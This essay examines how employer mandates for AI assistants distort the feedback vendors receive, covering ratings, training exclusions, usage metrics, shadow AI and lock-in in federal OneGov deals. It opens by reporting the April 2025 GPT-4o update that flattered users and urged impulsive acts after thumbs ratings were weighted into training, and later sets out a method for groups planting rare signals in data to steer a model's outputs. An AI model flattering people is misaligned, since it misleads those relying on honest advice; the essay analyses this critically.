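On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

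In a simplified example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen even when every rating is honest, as long as people enjoy praise a little more than criticism.

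OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

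OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. People usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds of reading an answer, but they may need weeks to find out whether its advice was good.

The episode is good evidence that ratings can affect a model, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. It also weakens the case for treating ratings as a vote that institutions wrongly take away from their staff, since more ratings don't necessarily produce a better assistant.

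But it does matter whose ratings remain. If private subscribers rate answers and institutional users mostly can't, the ratings will largely reflect what people like in their private conversations. A caseworker who has just compared a summary with the original file is better placed than most users to know when the summary is wrong, but her employer may have removed the button for rating it.

### Conversations that stay out of training

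Developers can learn more from a conversation than from a rating. They may see a user correct the same mistake three times, rephrase the question and then give up. But by default, OpenAI does not train its models on institutional customers' conversations. Its enterprise privacy commitments, updated in January 2026, cover the Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT, and the service customers use to build their own products. The exclusion covers both what users type and what the model answers, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had made broadly similar commitments to business customers by 2025.

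The administrator of a managed ChatGPT account may be able to change the default and opt in to sharing its data, including prompts, uploaded files and answers, to improve OpenAI's models. Staff can't opt in for their own accounts if they want OpenAI to learn from a bad answer, or opt out if they object to sharing. The administrator may also be able to read, export and delete conversations. While someone is signed in to such an account, the institution's agreement replaces OpenAI's ordinary terms of use and privacy policy, and the user has to ask the administrator for a copy of that agreement.

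Vendors can still analyse conversations that they leave out of training. In July 2026 ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms, recorded that OpenAI may run business data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to understand how people use its services. A classifier could show that university staff often ask for help with statistics, but it is much less likely to show that the help was subtly wrong. The usage dashboards that institutions receive have a similar weakness.

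The exclusion does protect privacy. Models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them to strangers, and developers have no dependable way to remove a single document from a finished model. Keeping a benefit claimant's file out of training avoids this risk. The claimant isn't in the conversation and hasn't consented, so the official shouldn't be free to offer the file for training in the hope of a better assistant.

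The exclusion prevents only one use of the text, though. The file still reaches the vendor's servers, where software may scan it, a breach could expose it, and the institution's administrators may be able to read it. An institution could keep that protection and still help the developer by collecting examples of failures and sending them on with personal details removed, but this takes staff time, which a private subscriber's conversation doesn't require.

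### When a group's data counts for nothing

Users sometimes organise to influence a model through the data they produce. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes algorithmic collective action as users coordinating to steer a machine learning model towards a shared goal. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers have studied ways to give underrepresented artists more exposure on music streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

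Hardt and co-authors set out the theory in 2023. Their α is the share of the population that takes part, where the population consists of the people whose data the firm learns from. If the group's altered data follow a distribution P* and everybody else's follow P₀, the firm trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

In one strategy, each member adds an unusual signal to their data, such as a rare character in a document, and pairs it with the label that the group wants the model to learn. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives this label to a randomly chosen item once somebody has added the signal to it. If the firm's model is the best possible fit to its training data, then

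S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal by chance. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much more strongly ordinary data with the signal point to some other label than to the group's. A small group can succeed if its signal is rare, because the group then supplies most of the examples with that signal that the firm sees.

Suppose that one ordinary document in a thousand contains the signal and that Δ is 1, the worst case. A group that makes up 1% of the population is then guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the guaranteed success rate falls to 0.1%, and for smaller groups the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

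A licence that excludes conversations from training sets α to zero for the people it covers. The bound is undefined at zero because it divides by α, but the mixture reduces to P = P₀. Even if ten thousand employees put the same signal in every prompt for a year, the developer's training data would be unchanged. They can't influence the model in this way unless the administrator opts in.

Employees under such a licence also can't hold a data strike, in which users put pressure on a firm by withholding data it needs. They already contribute nothing to training, so they have nothing to withhold.

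Opting in would help most if users worked together. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) considers M groups of equal size, each with its own aim. Writing D for the interference from each rival group, a group's guarantee requires

p > (M − 1)D + (M / ᾱ)κ

where p is the share of the group's data that carries its signal and ᾱ is the combined share of all the groups. κ covers the influence of everyone else's data, together with sampling and training errors. If the same number of people split into twice as many groups, the last term roughly doubles. Staff at ten universities with ten different requests would therefore have a harder time than one coordinated group.

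The bounds come from models that sort items into categories. Developers train chat assistants in several stages and filter the data, and they would probably treat a planted signal as an attack, so the percentages above don't carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. The result at α = 0 also holds for these assistants, because data that never enter training can't affect the model. Employees can still take part through private accounts at home, where α may be above zero, though they can't properly use work documents there.

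### Tests, usage and published rules

Before releasing a new version, developers often run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If people return more often to one version, that counts in its favour.

Comparing how many users return to each version of an assistant is less sensitive when some of them have to use it. Suppose a worse version cuts the share of voluntary users who return the following week from 80% to 76%. If 60% of the people in the test need the assistant for work and return regardless, the overall drop is 1.6 percentage points instead of 4. A developer can avoid this by testing only on private subscribers, but then institutional users have no part in the decision. OpenAI says that it tests on a small number of its users but doesn't say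 which.

OpenAI's release notes show how it uses observed behaviour to change its products. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its standard and light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February. In May it announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, as part of phasing out models with limited use. A lawyer under a mandate has to accept what most users prefer, even if she would rather wait another minute for a more careful reading of a contract.

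Institutional users sometimes benefit from getting changes later. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o3-pro to private subscribers before Enterprise customers, who got o3-pro about a week later. A similar delay would have spared institutions the sycophantic update, which OpenAI began withdrawing within four days. However, the notes mention delays only for new models, not for adjustments to existing ones.

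Users under a mandate can also comment on the documents that describe how a model should behave, since this requires no access to their conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback. OpenAI reported separately that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of these changes. Claude's constitution may have a more direct effect, because Claude uses it during training to criticise and revise its own answers, as Fortune reported in January 2026 when Anthropic published the current version. Lawfare questioned whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

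Such comments suit general questions, such as how firmly an assistant should disagree with its user. They help little with a fault that affects only one agency's work, since the rules already call for accurate answers.

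## Usage figures and unapproved use when one assistant is required

Once an employer requires staff to use a particular assistant, usage figures mostly measure how well the employer enforces that rule. Some dissatisfied users switch to a different assistant on their own phones, but neither the employer nor the vendor has a record of this.

### Compulsory software before AI

Researchers who study office software faced this problem decades before chat assistants existed. Their usual tool, the technology acceptance model, came from Fred Davis's 1986 doctoral thesis. In this model, a person's beliefs about whether a system will help with their job and whether it will be easy to use shape their attitude toward it. That attitude shapes their intention to use the system, which leads to use. The model assumes that the person can choose not to use the system.

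Brown, Massey, Montoya-Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested it on bank staff who had no such choice. According to *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model*, Ahmad and Basden's review of research on compulsory software, the bank trained staff on a new Computer Banking System and stopped the old one as soon as the new one was running. The study may have grown out of a project that Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown (1997) described in *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations*. It followed a holding company that had bought nearly 30 banks and was moving them all to the same software, and surveyed about 2,000 employees at 20 of the banks.

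Bank staff who found the new system useful felt better about it, but their attitude had no significant effect on whether they intended to keep using it. When Brown and colleagues left attitude out of the model, ease of use predicted intention better than usefulness did. Usefulness is usually the better predictor among people who can choose whether to use a system.

If the same holds for AI assistants, use is an unreliable measure of their quality. Chat assistants are very easy to use, so compulsory use could stay high even if the answers were mediocre. The comparison isn't exact, because a bank clerk can't process a payment without the bank's system, but an official can still write a summary without the assistant. Use of a required assistant therefore probably still indicates something about its quality, but less than use of one that people have chosen.

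People can comply fully with a mandate and still use the system poorly. Ahmad and Basden describe a hospital system that nurses had to use for their patients' care plans. The nurses did enter their changes, so a count of entries would have looked fine. But they saved the changes up for the end of the day or week, so a colleague who opened a plan at noon could be reading old information.

Another study in the review compared two companies that made a new system compulsory with two that left it optional. Where use was compulsory, what managers and colleagues wanted directly affected people's intention to use the system, but this effect faded over the first three months as people gained experience. The study found no such effect at the companies that left use optional. High use soon after a compulsory launch may therefore reflect management's enthusiasm more than the staff's.

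One bank's treasury department introduced a compulsory system that the users had helped to design. Within a few months, the department had high staff turnover and complaints from both the front and back offices. The managers then decided to measure satisfaction rather than use, because usage figures would have been uninformative for a compulsory system.

### Thirty million seats

The gap between what employers buy and what users prefer is fairly easy to see with Microsoft Copilot, because Microsoft reports its sales to investors and pollsters ask the public about it. Microsoft first disclosed its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had 15 million among 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had more than 30 million by July, about 6% of the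 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported in October. The January count excluded subscribers who had only the basic Copilot Chat, so it left out many of the people whose employer gives them no other assistant.

The number of seats reflects employers' decisions to buy an assistant. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, and the accounting firm KPMG is extending it to its workforce of more than 276,000, so two decisions will account for about 780,000 seats. According to Microsoft, the NHS decided after a trial in which Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. A trial like this is much better evidence of value than the number of seats, although Microsoft didn't explain how the NHS had measured the time.

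Microsoft also reports use, which it calls high when more than 80% of a customer's users are active each month. It says the time customers take to reach that level after deployment has fallen from months to days. Staff can hardly have formed a view of an assistant within days. The number of conversations per user, which nearly doubled in a year, is more informative because an employee who opens Copilot only to comply has no reason to keep coming back. Some of the increase may come from people starting again after a bad answer, but very likely not all of it.

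Satisfaction is the right thing to measure under a mandate, and Microsoft's figures on it are encouraging but incomplete. In July the company said that Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that they had risen by nearly another 20% by October. Microsoft gave neither the scale nor the starting point. Together the two increases multiply the score by about 2.4, so if the score is the percentage of satisfied users, it was at most about 42% a year earlier. Copilot may well have become much better in that year, but many of its users may have spent the previous year with an assistant they didn't like.

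Surveys of the general public put Copilot well behind ChatGPT. Pew Research Center asked US adults in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026), and Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults in early March which services they had used in the past week. The order is different among US businesses, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, which gives the share that had approved each assistant or were actively using it in July 2026.

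| Assistant | Businesses, approved or in use (Morning Consult) | Adults who ever use it (Pew) | Adults who used it in the past week (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| ChatGPT | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Copilot | 45% | 17% | 11% |

Businesses approve or use Copilot almost as often as ChatGPT, and Copilot ranks first among those with at least 1,000 employees. But nearly three times as many adults had used ChatGPT as Copilot in the past week. The Ipsos survey, run with the research group Epoch AI, shows a similar contrast within a single sample, with Copilot leading among people who use a paid service. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) attributes that lead mainly to employers getting Copilot with Microsoft 365.

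None of these surveys gave the same people several assistants and recorded which one they picked. Some respondents use ChatGPT because their employer bought it, and many have never tried Copilot. Some evidence also suggests that people come to like the assistant they have at work. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* compared personal use of each assistant among people who had encountered it at work and people who hadn't. The difference was largest for Copilot, slightly smaller for Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, and much smaller for ChatGPT, which people were already using at home. Workplace exposure may have led some people to use Copilot by choice, but people who take to AI at work may also be more willing to use it elsewhere.

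The software company Salesforce provides a more direct comparison because its staff can use ChatGPT, Gemini and the company's own products, and it tracks how much each team uses particular assistants. According to 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*, the company's dashboards showed use of its own Agentforce falling by more than 60% in various teams, while use of Slackbot, another Salesforce product, was much higher. Many teams also used ChatGPT more than Gemini. Agentforce is a platform for building agents, so its decline may partly reflect a change in the work, but Salesforce could still see people moving from one tool to another. If it had allowed only Agentforce, those people would have had to keep using it or stop using AI, and executives were pressing everyone to use AI daily.

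An employer that requires staff to use AI can still learn which products they prefer if it lets them choose. Total use will reflect the pressure to use AI, but the employer can see staff preferences in each product's share of that use.

### Targets and leaderboards

Usage figures become even less reliable when managers reward people for raising them. Amazon had a usage target of more than 80% and a leaderboard called KiroRank, which scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's own coding platform. Kiro was also the subject of a dispute with engineers who wanted Claude Code. Some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, which raised Amazon's computing costs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president,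 reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

Amazon said it had closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media, in *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. Some admitted to cheating. Mediaweek reported that one employee cheated after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. For this employee, padding the figures was a sensible response to the instruction to use AI more.

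Besides Kiro, Amazon employees used MeshClaw, an in-house product for building agents. They automated unnecessary work with it to consume more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted reports of similar behaviour at other large technology companies.

Tokens are an especially poor measure because the number of tokens a task uses can differ so much from its value. Suppose an engineer uses 200,000 tokens to find a fault in a payment system, while a colleague uses 20 million by leaving an agent to rewrite the same notes overnight. A ranking by tokens gives the colleague a hundred times the engineer's score. If a developer then studied the most active users to learn what people value, it would give the most attention to the rewritten notes.

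How a vendor charges affects who notices padded use. Under a fixed price per seat, padding costs the vendor money but doesn't raise the institution's bill. Microsoft is moving towards charging for use as well as seats, and planned to make this the default for eligible services on its small-business Copilot licences from 1 December 2026, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Millward reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't want customers "token-maxxing". An employer that pays for each task has a reason to ask what the tasks are for, and a vendor loses revenue when people use the assistant less, even if every seat remains under contract. That would restore a little of the information vendors used to get when users left. The vendor would also earn money from any padding the employer failed to catch.

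### Leaving without telling anyone

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is the use of an assistant the institution hasn't allowed. An analyst whose employer provides only Copilot might draft a report with Claude on her own laptop, paste the result into Word and say nothing. This is a form of exit, but she still counts as an active Copilot user if she asks it something trivial once a week.

People have good reasons to use an unapproved assistant. They get the tool that suits the task, perhaps one they already know well, without waiting a year for a procurement decision. They also get credit at work for a better report, while complaining to the IT department would probably get them nothing. But they risk discipline, and they can't ask the helpdesk for help or openly show colleagues a method that works.

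Estimates of how common unapproved use is depend heavily on the question asked. Epoch AI's closest figures compare users by who pays for their account. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 76% of those with an employer-paid subscription used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 38% of those on free versions. A great deal of work is evidently done on accounts that employers don't pay for.

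Unapproved use could be higher or lower than these percentages. Epoch AI didn't ask whether the employer allowed the account, and many employers have no rule against free assistants, so some of the use counted may have been permitted. The figures may also miss some unapproved use, because someone who uses a private account mainly for recipes and occasionally for a confidential contract counts as a personal user. A survey that asked directly about breaking the rules would miss some cases too, since some people would deny it. The Swedish Transport Administration's review established that unapproved use existed in one agency, but its count of ten tools doesn't show how many people used them.

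Approving an assistant may reduce unapproved use. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes employees using personal accounts for work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because their employers were slow to provide an assistant. The business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini then brought these tools into official use. This explanation is convincing when the employer licenses the assistant people were already using. If the employer licenses a different one and forbids the rest, people who don't find the approved assistant good enough still have a reason to use a private account.

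Unapproved use puts confidential data at risk and leaves the institution without a record of how someone produced a document. If a false figure turns up in a report, nobody can check the conversation it came from, and the author has a reason to hide the source. The institution may also make a poor decision about renewing the approved assistant, because its dashboard still counts people who have stopped relying on it as users.

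The vendor also can't tell when users take their difficult work elsewhere, because an account that sends short, easy requests may simply belong to someone with simple needs. The rival assistant's developer receives the difficult work through private accounts and, depending on their settings, may train on it. A company that the institution chose not to buy from can therefore learn from the institution's most demanding users. Hirschman's Nigerian railway lost its most demanding shippers in much the same way, but it could see that their freight had gone.

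### Blocks and network logs

Blocking unapproved chatbots is probably worthwhile for preventing leaks, even if the institution loses some information about usage. Much careless disclosure happens because a chatbot is one browser tab away from the document. If the tab won't open, most people won't retype three pages into a phone. Redirecting them to an approved assistant, as in Stockholm, should work better than prohibition alone, because it gives them another way to finish the task.

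The remaining leaks become harder to find, however. Suppose that 100 employees paste sensitive text into unapproved assistants each week, and that a block stops 80 of them while 20 switch to their phones. The block has cut leaks by 80%, but the institution could have detected all 100 on its own network and can't see the 20. Some of those 20 employees may photograph the screen or send the file to a private e-mail address, which leaves more copies outside the institution's control. An institution that counts only what crosses its network would conclude that it had stopped all the leaks.

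Blocking a service can also create a record of demand, since a web filter can log every attempt to reach it. If the translation department tries to open Claude 300 times in a week and the finance department never does, somebody should ask the translators why. Unlike surveys, logs don't depend on people admitting or remembering what they did.

Usage logs are most informative while people can still choose their assistant. DeskTime (2026), which sells time-tracking software, followed tens of thousands of workers over three years and found that ChatGPT was still the most popular assistant but was losing share to Gemini and Claude. Time spent in AI tools grew 2.6 times from 2023 to 2024 and 2.8 times in the following year. An employer with similar records could see its staff turning to a new product and ask what that product did better.

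After a block, the same log becomes misleading. People stop trying the forbidden site after a few failed attempts, so the number of attempts falls whether they have come to like the approved assistant or moved to their phones. The log also records which site they tried to reach but not what they wanted to do there. It usually belongs to the security team, which may investigate an attempt as a breach, and the people who negotiate with the vendor never see it.

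An institution can avoid part of this loss by studying its traffic before the block begins and asking the heaviest users of other assistants what they use them for. These users will answer more frankly if the institution promises not to punish them. The institution could then test the approved assistant on the same tasks and report the failures to the vendor, which would otherwise not learn of them.

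## How a purchase becomes hard to reverse

An institution that learns its assistant is failing some of its staff can complain to the vendor or switch to another one. If it switches, it has to pay for the new licence, spend further money and staff time on the move, and accept some risk that the move goes badly. Economists call the burdens beyond the licence switching costs. An institution is locked in when these are high enough to keep it with a vendor it wouldn't choose afresh.

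Security accreditation is one reason an AI assistant is hard to replace. US agencies rely on FedRAMP, a government programme that authorises cloud services at several levels of security. Elsewhere, an institution may do its own risk assessment, like the one Copilot passed in Stockholm, and would have to repeat it for a replacement. If the rival already has approval, most of this work is unnecessary.

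Connectors, which let an assistant read an institution's mail, calendars and shared files, take longer to set up. The IT department has to set and test the permissions for each one, so that a trainee who asks about salaries doesn't receive the personnel files. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections that its main competitors adopted. It saves some programming but little of the work on permissions.

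Staff can copy saved prompts to a new system in minutes, although they may work less well with a different model. Agents, which carry out a series of steps, are harder to move because people often build them in the vendor's own tool, and a rival's tool usually can't open them.

Many assistants also remember information about their users. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025) that the more a company learns about people, the less inclined they will be to leave, whatever the quality of its product. They were writing about consumers, and an assistant at work may remember less personal information, but it can still store details about a user's projects, colleagues and preferred style that a replacement would have to learn.

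Retraining is probably the biggest obstacle to switching for an institution with many users, such as California State University, which licenses ChatGPT for its whole system. A course takes an afternoon, but people may need months to learn which tasks they can trust a new assistant with. If the old assistant came bundled with office software, an institution that drops it may also lose a discount on its word processor and e-mail.

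### A low price first, a higher one later

In 1987, the economist Paul Klemperer worked out how switching costs affect prices, and in 2007 he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the theory. The simplest version has two periods. In the first, vendors compete for a buyer who can choose any of them. In the second, the buyer already uses one vendor's product and would have to spend s to switch. If a rival charges p for an equally good product, the buyer stays as long as the current vendor charges no more than p + s.

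If the rival charges $240 per seat per year and switching costs a one-time $150 per seat, the incumbent can charge up to $390 per seat for a one-year renewal. For a two-year renewal, moving to the rival would cost 2 × $240 + $150 = $630 per seat, so the incumbent can charge up to $315 a year. Over five years, the limit falls to $270 a year. In general, ignoring discounting, the annual limit is p + s/n, where p is the rival's annual price, s is the switching cost and n is the length of the renewal in years.

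In the first year, the vendors know that the winner can collect an extra $150 later, so they compete for that too. If a seat costs $240 a year to supply and competition removes all profit, the winner charges $90 in the first year and $390 in the second. The buyer pays $480 in total, the same as two years would have cost without a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargains-then-ripoffs".

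A buyer that accepts a very low opening price therefore won't necessarily lose overall. It loses if it fails to foresee the renewal price, or if it spends the first year's saving and has no budget for the increase. The official who negotiated the bargain may also have changed jobs by the renewal.

The incumbent also doesn't always charge the maximum. A rival that offers $100 of free migration help lowers the most the incumbent can charge for a one-year renewal from $390 to $290. A vendor that charges everyone the same price can't raise it for existing customers without putting off new ones, and in a fast-growing market the new ones may matter more. The buyer can also get the renewal price written into the first contract, while it still has other offers.

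### The dollar offers

The US government's OneGov programme is a rough test of the theory. Under it, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, negotiates with software companies on behalf of the whole government. On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Six days later it added Claude for $1, open to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025), and by 21 August it had added Gemini for $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025).

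The case for buying this way is strong. Agencies had been paying different prices for identical software, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*, and a single negotiator can bargain with their combined spending. Agencies could also try an assistant before committing to a long procurement. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that by May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made the assistants available to about 3.4 million people. GSA later put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion for 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each, but didn't explain which prices it was comparing.

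Federal procurement rules use the term "buying-in" for offering a price below cost and expecting to recover the loss later, for example through overpriced follow-on contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned in a March 2026 paper that the real costs of the offers would come after the promotional period. She expected little technical lock-in to any one product, but she was concerned about habit, because most people keep the tool they have when switching is a nuisance. She told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that held her projects.

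Agencies could learn little from the resellers' terms about what they would pay next. FedScoop found that Gemini customers had to renew "at a per user price" that the reseller Carahsoft did not list on its page. For Claude, Carahsoft stated that access would end with the offer and that the $1 covered only the basic Haiku and Sonnet models.

In August 2026, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Outcomes over the following months differed by vendor.

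| Assistant | Opening offer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Payment by use at 50% off, until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Payment by use at 40% off |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Opening offer extended to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per organisation | Opening offer due to run to 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Opening offer due to run to 30 April 2027 |

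OpenAI changed its pricing first, moving to charging by the token. Its new agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October, with no minimum order and no platform access fee (GSA, 2026). OpenAI is also waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), which would save an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year. Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), and then also switched to charging by the token (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its offer twice, the second time two days after it had lapsed (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

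Two of the three prices rose from almost nothing, as the theory predicts, but any promotional price would do the same. The theory also predicts that a locked-in buyer will eventually pay more than a rival would charge a new customer, and the published terms don't show this. Federal agencies pay 40 or 50% less than list price. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's web page, adds that the agreement has most-favoured pricing, normally a promise to match the best price that comparable customers get.

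GSA had predicted that vendors would not raise prices sharply. Graves's *OneGov Evolution* quotes an official as saying that if they did, "they may have five users instead of 3.4 million". Smeltzer also mentioned that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. Both points suggest that the government still had bargaining power. Five or six vendors had made near-free offers at the same time, so an agency facing a high bill for one assistant could move its staff to another. An institution that has spent the same year using one assistant and blocking the rest doesn't have this protection.

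When an agency pays by use, a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill, as an analyst at the research firm Forrester pointed out in a post that Wilkinson quotes. GSA advises agencies to set limits, so when the dollar offers end, employees may face a cap on how much they can ask. But an agency with no minimum order can move a tenth of its work to another assistant and immediately stop paying for that tenth, instead of having to choose between renewing every seat and leaving altogether.

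### When a department had to switch

Because language models all accept plain text, a user can paste the same question into Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT and get a usable answer from each. An institution might therefore expect to switch assistants over a weekend. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to do roughly that in March 2026, when agencies dropped Claude on the President's orders because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

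The President had allowed six months for phasing Claude out, but HHS e-mailed its staff on a Monday that they could no longer log in as of that day. The e-mail told them to move their work to the department's other approved assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. HHS had introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, so ChatGPT already had accreditation, accounts and some experienced users.

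The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, could switch models more easily because its staff used Claude through Elsa, an AI platform that the agency controlled. A banner on an internal website announced that Gemini would become the main model and encouraged people to start trying it while both were still available. The FDA could change the model without replacing the platform, which is the main attraction of a gateway.

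These moves support the view that models are easy to swap. The skills people had learned were harder to transfer. One FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one anonymous person's estimate, made before the change had taken full effect, and it is probably too high, because a reviewer who has learned to check every figure in a summary against the original study can do the same with Gemini. The employee also thought Claude was much better for serious scientific work, but that loss of quality shouldn't count as a switching cost, because it would matter just as much to someone who had never used either assistant.

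HHS later argued that it couldn't easily do without Claude. Federal workers began to regain access to Claude in April, after a court injunction in late March. In October, with the $1 offer about to end, the department announced that it would give Anthropic an interim contract without open competition, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026). It described the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Most assistants offer the functions it listed, such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. Tillipman read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence, and thought that the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for avoiding competition.

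The same department had shut off Claude in a day seven months earlier, so it could evidently manage without Claude. This time it extended an arrangement that worked rather than move people again. This looks like the habit Tillipman had described. Extending for a few months may also have been sensible, since HHS planned to hold a competition afterwards and buy from several vendors, and moving everyone twice would have been wasteful.

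*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that lock-in occurs at the application layer, in the products and workflows built on top of models. It argues that subsidised prices let large companies establish themselves there, and that switching costs then hold customers even after the models have become interchangeable. The FDA's experience fits this argument, since changing the model inside Elsa was easier than changing how reviewers worked. But HHS also dropped a whole product, which it could do because it had two others.

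Staying with a vendor can also be disruptive. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for example, some ChatGPT subscribers' workflows were disrupted. An institution whose vendor retires a model must retest its prompts and retrain some of its staff even if it stays. If that costs $60 a seat and moving to a rival costs $150, leaving at that moment costs only $90 more than staying. The best time to reconsider an assistant may therefore be when the vendor is about to change it.

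### Office software and the assistant inside it

Bundling can keep an institution with an assistant even when switching would be easy. Suppose an office suite costs $400 per seat per year, or $460 with the vendor's assistant. The institution needs the suite anyway, so the assistant costs it $60. A rival assistant at $240 has to be worth $180 more per seat every year, before counting the cost of moving. A better assistant can easily fall short of that, particularly if the people comparing prices aren't the ones who would use it.

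Microsoft's OneGov offer included a free first year of Copilot, 25% off its main government office package, and a multi-year discount on both. Google's offer for Gemini built on an earlier 71% discount on its own office software. Such packages have advantages, since the assistant works inside programs people already know and can use the institution's existing file permissions. Microsoft also waived its charges for moving data out of its cloud, which makes leaving cheaper.

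If the vendor later raises the price of the package, an institution that wants to leave may have to replace its e-mail and document systems along with the assistant, which costs far more than $150 a seat. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns more generally that large technology companies can use their control of distribution to keep new competitors from reaching the market.

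The closest precedent concerns Microsoft Teams, a program for workplace messages and meetings that Microsoft included in its office suites. Slack, a rival, complained to the European Commission in 2020. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell the suites without Teams at a lower price, make its office programs work better with competing products, and let customers take their Teams data with them. The Commission closed the case without fining Microsoft or finding that it had broken the law. The remedy addresses the right problem, because a separate price shows buyers what the extra product costs. But the commitments came five years after the complaint and do not cover Copilot.

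Regulators have since opened cases about assistants too. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for putting its assistant inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it told about 2.7 million household subscribers of a price rise that came with Copilot, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper plan without the assistant. That case is about misleading customers, so it wouldn't stop a vendor from bundling openly. Both cases involve consumers, who unlike employees can choose their own subscriptions.

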